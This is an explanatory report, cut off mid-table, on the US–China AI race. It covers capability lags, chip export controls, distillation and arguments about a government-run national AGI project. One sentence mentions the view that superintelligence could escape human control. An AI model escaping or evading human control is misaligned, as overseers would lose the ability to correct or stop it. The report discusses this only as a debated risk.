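# Would the United States win an AI race with China, and what would a government-run race look like?

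## What is meant by an AI race with China, and by a government-run race?

The "AI race" usually means the competition between the United States and China to build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies do most of the competing: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI on the American side, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu on the Chinese. American fears of losing date from 2017, and keeping the country dominant in AI has been federal policy since January 2025. Some advisers to Congress want the government to run the effort itself, on the model of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. China's president, Xi Jinping, speaks about AI differently, saying it should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

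### The basic terms

AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, so a government that promised to reach AGI first would have to decide what counts as AGI. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* reports that Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia thinks AGI has already arrived, while Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it "not a super useful term" in 2025.

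Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and it remains hypothetical. But the US government now uses the term more broadly. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, SI in the order covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and the White House applied the new name that week to a web portal for questions about government services. So when Trump told Pacific leaders in November 2026 that his country led the world in superintelligence, he was talking about AI in general.

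A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To train one, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images and other data through chips that adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its answers improve. These numbers are the model weights, and whoever copies them has the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone can run and alter them. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Compute is the computing power developers need to train and operate a model, including the chips and the electricity to run them.

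Washington has tried to slow China down by restricting its access to compute. US export controls, expanded sharply in October 2022, limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The controls have force because the supply chain depends on very few companies. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security side of trade with China, notes in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) that one Dutch firm, ASML, is the only producer of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chinese companies have got around the controls by using Nvidia chips remotely in data centres in Malaysia and other countries, and the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to prevent this, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

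Distillation can partly make up for a follower's shortage of chips. The follower asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Its model gains some of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost, though the USCC says the copy usually remains weaker than the original. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models through fraudulent accounts, and in September 2026 the NSA and the FBI warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by companies based in China.

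The lead is the time, in months, that the follower needs to match what the leader can do now. If an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese model first equals it in September, the lead in January was eight months. The lead does not measure how much better the leader's model is, because models improve more in eight months when progress is faster. If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can widen even while the lead stays at eight months.

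### Three contests under one name

People use "the AI race" for at least three different contests, and a country can be ahead in one while it trails in another.

An AI race can mean the contest to build the most capable model, which the United States leads. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, has no doubt that American reasoning models are more sophisticated, and says China is behind "but not by years". Sam Roggeveen discusses Wang's 2025 letter in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*.

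Another race is to put AI to use, across the home economy and in other countries' markets. China leads in at least one large part of it, the adoption of open models. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops* that other developers had adapted the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba more than 100,000 times on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, giving Qwen more derivatives there than any other model family. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that the United States has no open-weight rival at a competitive price and performance. These findings measure uptake among people who want cheap models they can modify, not which economy gets more output from AI. The committee also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

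The military contest depends on what armed forces can field, so the country with the best chatbot would not necessarily win it. The commission wrote in its 2026 annual report that China's army is actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, but it also sees a possible Chinese advantage in military robotics. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site 观察者网, reports that the commission argued in August that China's factories and industrial robots generate plentiful data for training robot software, for military as well as commercial use. This is a judgement about potential that has not been tested in combat.

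Which policies make sense depends on how winning is defined. David Sacks, Trump's first White House AI adviser, defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling American chips to Chinese companies can help the United States win. But if winning means having the most capable model, the same sale gives computing power to the only serious rival.

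### How far the government could go

A government can leave the race to companies, run it, or do something in between. A command-and-control race is one in which governments, not companies, set the goal, allocate the compute and direct the work. The table applies this definition to four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who allocates the compute | Command and control? |
|---|---|---|---|
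| Private companies competing | Companies | Companies | No |
| Companies with subsidies and security rules | Companies | Companies, within legal limits | No |
| Companies under government contracts and priorities | Companies and government | Companies, unless state orders take precedence | Only where the orders bind |
| One national project | Government | Government | Yes |

American policy since 2022 has mostly consisted of support and security rules that don't dictate what companies build. These include the export controls and the AI Action Plan of 2025, in which the Trump administration promised faster approval for AI infrastructure and fewer regulatory barriers. In June 2026 Trump added an order on cyber defence, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents as a way to protect government systems while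 keeping the country ahead.

Government contracts are harder to classify. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the software company Palantir won up to $10 billion in defence contracts and that Scale AI, which prepares training data, won one worth $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These sums are large for a supplier, but Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A customer of the Pentagon's size can shape some products without steering the industry. Contracting becomes command and control when a company isn't allowed to refuse the work, or when officials decide which projects get chips.

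A single national project meets every part of the definition. In 2024, the commission urged Congress to fund one, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, but neither country has such a project. Beijing backs its AI companies with policy and capital, but Transformer finds no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI effort would need.

### How "beating China" became American policy

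In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles immediately took notice. For some years, people who talked about a race were vague about what the winner would gain. In 2021 Robert Work, vice-chair of a national commission on AI and security, told reporters that the United States was narrowly ahead overall but that China led in three of six layers of the technology (Breaking Defense, 2021). He was describing a competition between industries with no clear end point.

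The argument sharpened in 2023, after ChatGPT made the technology famous. Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, collects statements from that spring. Altman told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry and let China move faster, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said the country had to "move fastest". President Joe Biden's public emphasis was different. His *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opened with the "promise and peril" of AI and went on to cover fraud, bias, lost jobs and national security. But some officials in his administration believed that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance, and they used the chip controls to hold China back.

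Two essays brought that belief to a wider audience in 2024. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that the survival of the free world was at stake. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies should scale up quickly and deny rivals the best chips. The commission's call for a national project came later that year.

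Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1, a model whose quality alarmed Washington. Within the week, the White House made it explicit policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Some of his advisers did not see this as a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction", and Sacks wanted market share. Trump himself has since come closer to describing a race with a finish line. Innocent reported in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (2026) that in September 2026 he declared the winner would gain a decisive global advantage.

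Transformer argues that AI companies sold Washington the idea of an AI race with China. Mark Zuckerberg invoked Chinese competitors before the Senate in 2018, while answering for a privacy scandal at Facebook. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, used money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to run a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's action plan, in support of requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

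There are several objections to the claim that "the industry" wrote the policy. Its largest members disagree about it, with Anthropic asking for tighter export controls and Nvidia calling the controls "misguided". Transformer's answer is that different groups of companies and funders influenced different presidents. China's 2017 plan was public, and its army's interest in Nvidia chips does not depend on anyone's lobbying. Transformer itself accepts that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's approach, so it is hard to separate companies with a stake in the policy from critics without one.

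The record supports only the conclusion that companies amplified the story of a race with China and used it to get things they wanted anyway. That is a reason to check executives' claims about Chinese intentions, but it isn't evidence that coming second would be harmless to the United States.

### What "America must win" asserts

The slogan combines four claims: there is a finish line, the United States can reach it first, racing is what gets it there, and arriving first leaves the country better off. Mateusz makes a similar division and observes that advocates usually defend the conclusion and leave the rest as background. The conclusion needs all four claims, so someone who thinks each is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the probability that all four are true at about 41 percent (0.8⁴).

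People who believe the race has a finish line define it as a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's progress accelerates and its lead keeps growing. The leader then uses that lead to build weapons and defences that no rival can match. People who expect AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power see no such finish line. Wang also doubts that there is one. He argues that Chinese developers follow closely, so unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States would lose its monopoly on superintelligence as it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen adds that being first with nuclear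 weapons mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second or third disadvantaged any country in the Cold War.

The claim that the United States can reach the goal first is about when the goal will be reached as well as who is ahead. A lead of some months matters little if the goal is decades away, because another country may take the lead long before then.

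The claim about racing depends partly on how China would respond. An all-out American effort might provoke China to match it, sabotage it, or, in the extreme case, launch a military strike to stop it. Advocates of racing usually reply that China will race whatever America does. Restraint gains nothing if they are right, but if China would race only in response, the American project would create the rival it was meant to beat.

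The last claim assumes that the winner can control what it has built. People who expect superintelligence to escape human control disagree on this point with those who expect it to bring dominance. Judging the claim also requires asking whether the United States ends up better off than it would have been without the race, since it could finish ahead of China and still be worse off. Suppose national welfare is 100 for America and 90 for China before the race, and 70 and 30 after it. America's lead has grown from 10 points to 40, but Americans are 30 points worse off.

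## How far ahead is the United States now?

On most broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese models did about as well as the best American models had done six or seven months earlier. Published estimates of the gap range from a couple of weeks to nine months, largely because the testers measured different abilities. The American lead depends on a much larger supply of chips, and China has kept the gap small partly by training its models on the output of American ones.

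### What the tests found

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. When it compared open-weight models with closed ones instead, the average lag since January 2026 was four months. People often quote that figure as China's lag because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private. Individual scores also have wide margins of error. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, with an interval from 155 to 166. The intervals overlap, so a lag calculated from one pair of models could easily be wrong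 by months.

Hacking is an AI skill that particularly worries governments. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the best open-weight models, both Chinese, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then had it attack simulated company networks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's February model, Opus 4.6, on the short tasks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag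 of six to seven months in hacking for the newer GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so this is not evidence that the gap widened over the summer.

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people said that China had caught up, and the claim returned when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). The ranking came from Arena, a company that evaluates models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

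A week after the release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test that pointed the other way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave K3 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn each into a working attack. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The assessment is preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin because it comes from one benchmark. The assessment doesn't estimate the lag in months, but Chris McGuire, in a discussion published by CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations), takes the results to mean about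 six. K3 may well be excellent at making web pages and much weaker at long attacks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that an earlier, broader CAISI test put DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, about eight months behind.

The smallest-looking estimate of the American lead, 2.7 percent, comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena's ranking in March. The percentage means very little because Arena's scale, like chess ratings, has an arbitrary zero point, and only the differences between scores matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any of the match-ups. Under the standard rating formula, a 39-point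 lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a narrow margin, but it measures what people like in ordinary use, where many questions are too easy to separate the models. Bloomberg Intelligence's gap of 6 percent, reported in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, is based on different scores, so the two percentages are not comparable.

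By late November the American lead had widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change to the index, which added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The article forecasts that China's lag will grow to as much as nine months.

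### Looking back and looking forward

All the figures in months measure how long ago the leader performed as well as the follower does now. The lead is how long the follower will still need to reach the leader's current level. The blogger scaling01 separates the two in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and notes that analysts usually report the first because the second is a forecast. They are equal only if the follower keeps up the leader's past pace. Epoch's numbers show that the two can differ widely. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on the index. That is roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover.

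Release dates also hide part of the lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's seven for this reason. The two months are the author's own estimate, but the lead is probably longer than release dates suggest. The gap also looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one. Six to nine months is a reasonable range for the lead in overall ability in late 2026, with shorter gaps in some kinds of coding and in conversation.

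### How much lead the chips should buy

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated the lead from compute. According to ChinaTalk, IFP takes the top American labs to have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one that Epoch observes.

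A short formula shows what the step from compute to months assumes. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much of it as the follower, and both countries' effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when *g* to the power *t* equals *R*. Taking logarithms and converting to months gives

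lead = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

With *R* = 16 and a lead of 13 months, *g* is about 13. So IFP's two numbers are consistent if better chips, more chips and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by about 13 each year.

The same growth rate provides a check on the distillation estimate. In 6.5 months, effective compute grows by a factor of 13^(6.5/12), or about 4, so distillation would help China as much as having four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same figure. A fourfold gain closes half of a 16-fold gap, measured in months, because months depend on the logarithm of the ratio and 4 is the square root of 16. The match confirms that the formula reproduces IFP's arithmetic, but it is not evidence that effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The lead is sensitive to that number, as the table shows.

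| Lead in months, before distillation | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 13× a year | Growth of 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US has 5× the compute | 12.0 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| US has 16× the compute | 20.7 | 13.0 | 9.8 |
| US has 50× the compute | 29.2 | 18.3 | 13.8 |

The ratio is uncertain too. An older forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI progress, put the ratio at about five to one and the lead at three to six months. At 13-fold annual growth, each doubling of the ratio adds only 3.2 months, so even a very large advantage in chips produces a fairly short lead.

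The formula treats the two countries' software as equally good. ChinaTalk doubts the argument that a shortage of chips has taught Chinese labs to do more with each one. It cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason for labs with less compute to find efficiencies faster than labs that can run more experiments. But labs with less compute can borrow the efficiencies that others find. Epoch points out that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had disclosed little about how it worked. ChinaTalk calls all such gains "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. A follower can buy last year's training data cheaply, read about methods that have already worked, or steal a model's weights. If these gains come on top of distillation, China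 owes more than 6.5 months of progress to American work.

### What distillation can and can't do

Distillation has become more valuable because American labs have changed how they train. They now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a hard problem many times and learns from the successes, which takes a lot of compute. A follower can skip most of the failed attempts by training on the leader's successful answers. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 percent to 45.8 percent by training it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. Because DeepSeek distilled its own model, the experiment shows how well the technique works but doesn't show how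 much any Chinese lab took from America.

The main evidence that Chinese firms distill American models comes from the American companies. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. 80,000 Hours attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, over three months, to Alibaba alone. Distillation is also widespread outside the leading labs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Beijing encourages it as a cheap way to bring AI into factories, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing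 specific.

Analysts disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, in the Hindustan Times article, thinks the gap could almost double without it, which is close to IFP's estimate. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It argues that most distillation is routine cleaning and processing of existing data, which many models could do, and that the campaigns Anthropic described had mixed results. The think tank Brookings also says these campaigns don't fully explain how Chinese labs built world-class models. Message counts can't settle the question, because a million well-chosen coding sessions may teach a model more than a hundred million casual exchanges. IFP's 6.5-month estimate is best read as a rough central guess, since it relies on DeepSeek's experiments and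 other scarce evidence.

American labs are now running a rough test of how much distillation helps Chinese labs. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for patterns of use that suggest copying. Anthropic says the measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. If distillation keeps Chinese models half a year closer to American ones and the measures continue to work, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. But the measures may fail, because resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine reveals its actions even when its reasoning is hidden. Chinese labs appear to have copied coding more than any other skill.

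Copying American models can help China narrow the gap but is unlikely to put it ahead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever put ByteDance in front. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The American lead will stay short for as long as copying works.

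### Chips, money, electricity and people

The two countries are strong in different inputs. The table's chip figures come from 80,000 Hours, its investment figures from Stanford as reported by The Next Web (2026), and its electricity figures from SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*.

| Input | United States | China | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute in use | – | – | US, about 16 to 1 |
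| New AI computing power made | – | – | US, about 50 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | US, about 23 to 1 |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 54 GW | over 540 GW | China, about 10 to 1 |

The investment figures leave out state money, so they understate China's total by an unknown amount. But income also indicates that the United States is ahead, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

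China's first constraint is chips. Its factories can't buy the machines that print the most advanced chips, and they can't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16 percent of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading designer, is producing in 2026 use Chinese-made memory. The shortage is clearest when companies run finished models for users. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, the company publicly acknowledged users' complaints that the model was very slow. According to CFR, DeepSeek has admitted that it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. Without enough chips, a country can have a near-frontier model and still get much less work out of it.

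Electricity is the more likely limit for the United States. SAN cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 9 percent of the country's demand. That is an average draw of roughly 49 gigawatts. China added more than ten times that much generating capacity in 2025, though solar and wind farms deliver only a fraction of their rated capacity over a year. For now, American companies are also short of chips. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next. Power will matter more as the chips arrive, but China needs chips to use its surplus electricity for AI.

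The American advantage is weakest in research talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, and more of those who studied in China are staying there to work. According to Stanford figures reported by SAN, the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. America still employs many of the people it attracted earlier, so the fall will take years to affect its labs fully. Insiders in China don't expect talent to make up for the country's disadvantage in chips soon. Justin Lin, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told CNN that the chance of China overtaking the United States within three to five years was below 20 percent.

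### What the export controls have done

The controls have kept China from buying the best chips openly, but Chinese companies have found other ways to get American computing power. 80,000 Hours expects that about two-thirds of China's AI compute will still come from American chips at the end of 2027. Chinese firms have legally bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the limits. Washington also approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 in January 2026, although Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it. Smugglers bring in other chips, and in one case they replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand.

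Renting is the largest channel. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home. IFP estimates that such remote access will make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

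A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, targets this channel. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will give Chinese-headquartered or Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. The 300 servers in Malaysia, at the usual eight chips each, would have held about three times as many. Chips already in place can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese firms, and operators who already serve such firms have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,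 Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The department is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the details.

The formula gives a rough estimate of what the rule could achieve. Removing the rented quarter of China's computing power would raise the American advantage from 16 to about 21 times and extend the lead by about 1.3 months. Removing a third would add 1.9 months. By comparison, stopping distillation completely would add 6.5 months. The calculation probably understates the effect on individual labs, because they often rent their best chips and use them for training. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has postponed releases since the rule came in. The rule's effect will also depend heavily on enforcement. After Washington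 threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

### Do the controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls have substantially slowed China even though Washington enforced them late and left gaps. RAND says that stopping a single training run is hard, but that holding back the whole industry is easier because it also needs chips for experiments and customers. That fits Chinese companies' difficulty in serving their own models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) also finds that China has a large and growing deficit in computing power. Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower half of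 that range is plausible on IFP's numbers, which give 13 months without distillation, or about 15 if China also lost the third of its compute that it rents. The upper end is out of reach, since IFP's formula gives only about 18 months even if China lost all of its American chips, which provide about two-thirds of its compute. Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, so it gains commercially from the policy it recommends.

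Critics reply that the controls have given China's chipmakers the customers they lacked. Before 2023, Nvidia had over 90 percent of China's AI chip market and domestic chips had almost none. Domestic chips now have more than 40 percent, SAN reports. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's tools to Huawei's. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued for years that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia stood to earn billions from such sales, but Beijing's reluctance to let Chinese firms buy the H200 suggests that its officials fear such dependence.

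The critics are right that the controls encourage China to make its own chips, but for now it makes too few for this to outweigh the controls' benefits. A 40 percent share of a market that is short of chips is still a small number of chips, and the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry before the controls began in October 2022, so they did not cause all of its growth. They have made a Chinese substitute more urgent and more profitable while denying China the tools to build it quickly. If AGI is a few years away, the delay matters more than the substitute. Over 15 or 20 years, China could well solve its problems with memory and chipmaking machines, and the United States would then have lost both a customer and its leverage.

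## Would government direction help the United States or China more?

If both governments took over their AI industries, China would probably gain more, or at least lose less. The American lead depends on companies that raise enormous sums, hire from all over the world and change direction quickly, and a national project could disrupt all of that. The United States would still gain, possibly a lot, from pooling its chips and guarding better against spies. Neither country has run a national project to build AGI, so this judgement rests on estimates, interviews and the record of other technologies.

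| Factor | Who gains more from state control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling compute | Probably the United States | More users seem to share its chips |
| Power and data centres | The United States at first, China later | America is closer to running short of power, while China lacks chips |
| Researchers | China | American labs depend on foreigners, who may not get clearance |
| Money | China | American investors already spend far more than a federal project would |
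| Secrecy | The United States | The leader has more to steal |
| Speed of decisions | China, slightly | American companies have more speed to lose |
| Dropping a failing approach | Neither | Rival labs in both countries already try different methods |
| Putting AI to use | China | The state can override objections about jobs and copyright |

### The case for companies and the case for the state

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that nationalising AI would hand the lead to America's competitors. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that the government built the atomic bomb through top-down control, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has a much larger role in the economy. He also notes that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. He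 expects bureaucratic procurement to destroy the companies that drive progress. He still wants the armed forces to buy AI, and in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) he recommends capitalism combined with "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement".

Chessen and Martell (2025), a former diplomat and the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, object to a Manhattan Project for a different reason. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, they warn that it would contribute to a race that the United States might not win. AI development needs huge data centres and power plants, and China excels at building on that scale. They think China could partly make up for its weaker chips by using more of them. Chessen and Martell oppose a secret military project but not government spending, and they propose a large federal programme modelled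 on Apollo, which would work in the open and help schools, hospitals and small businesses use AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a national project. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks private companies can't protect their models from the full force of Chinese espionage, and that only a government can bring together the best scientists, use every available chip and defend the data centres against attack. He thinks the labs might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without being literally nationalised.

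Harris and Harris (2025), of the firm Gladstone AI, reach a similar conclusion about security in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. Harris and Harris believe Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that until this changes "there is no lead for us to lose". But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some in government, didn't think the government would run such a project well from day to day. The report recommends a partnership in which officials supervise the work and control security while the companies build the models.

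Both camps accept some government role but see limits to what officials can do. They disagree about whether theft or bureaucracy threatens the American lead more.

### Pooling the chips

A national project could give one team far more compute than any American lab has now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together, the five used about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as many as OpenAI.

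Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the five frontier labs probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Companies use much of the rest to choose advertisements and videos for users, or rent it to cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world total, or about 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold.

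China has much less computing power to pool. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A second estimate, based on how much computing Chinese users need, is 2.8 million, but it comes with a warning that both estimates could be wrong.

If each government pooled all the compute in its country, the country whose largest developer had held the smaller share of national compute would gain relative to the other. Suppose the United States has compute *U* and China has compute *C*, and their largest developers hold shares *a* and *b* of those totals. The ratio of the leading American developer's compute to the leading Chinese developer's is *aU*/*bC* before pooling and *U*/*C* after it. Pooling therefore multiplies the American advantage by *b*/*a*.

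With *U* at 14 million, *C* at 2.7 million and OpenAI as the largest American developer, *a* is about 12.5 percent. The values of *b* in the table are assumptions. The last column uses the earlier formula for turning compute into months, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year.

| Largest Chinese developer's share (*b*) | Leaders' ratio before pooling | Ratio after both pool | Change in the US lead |
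|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.9 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 | −4.3 months |
| 12.5% | 5.2 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 | none |
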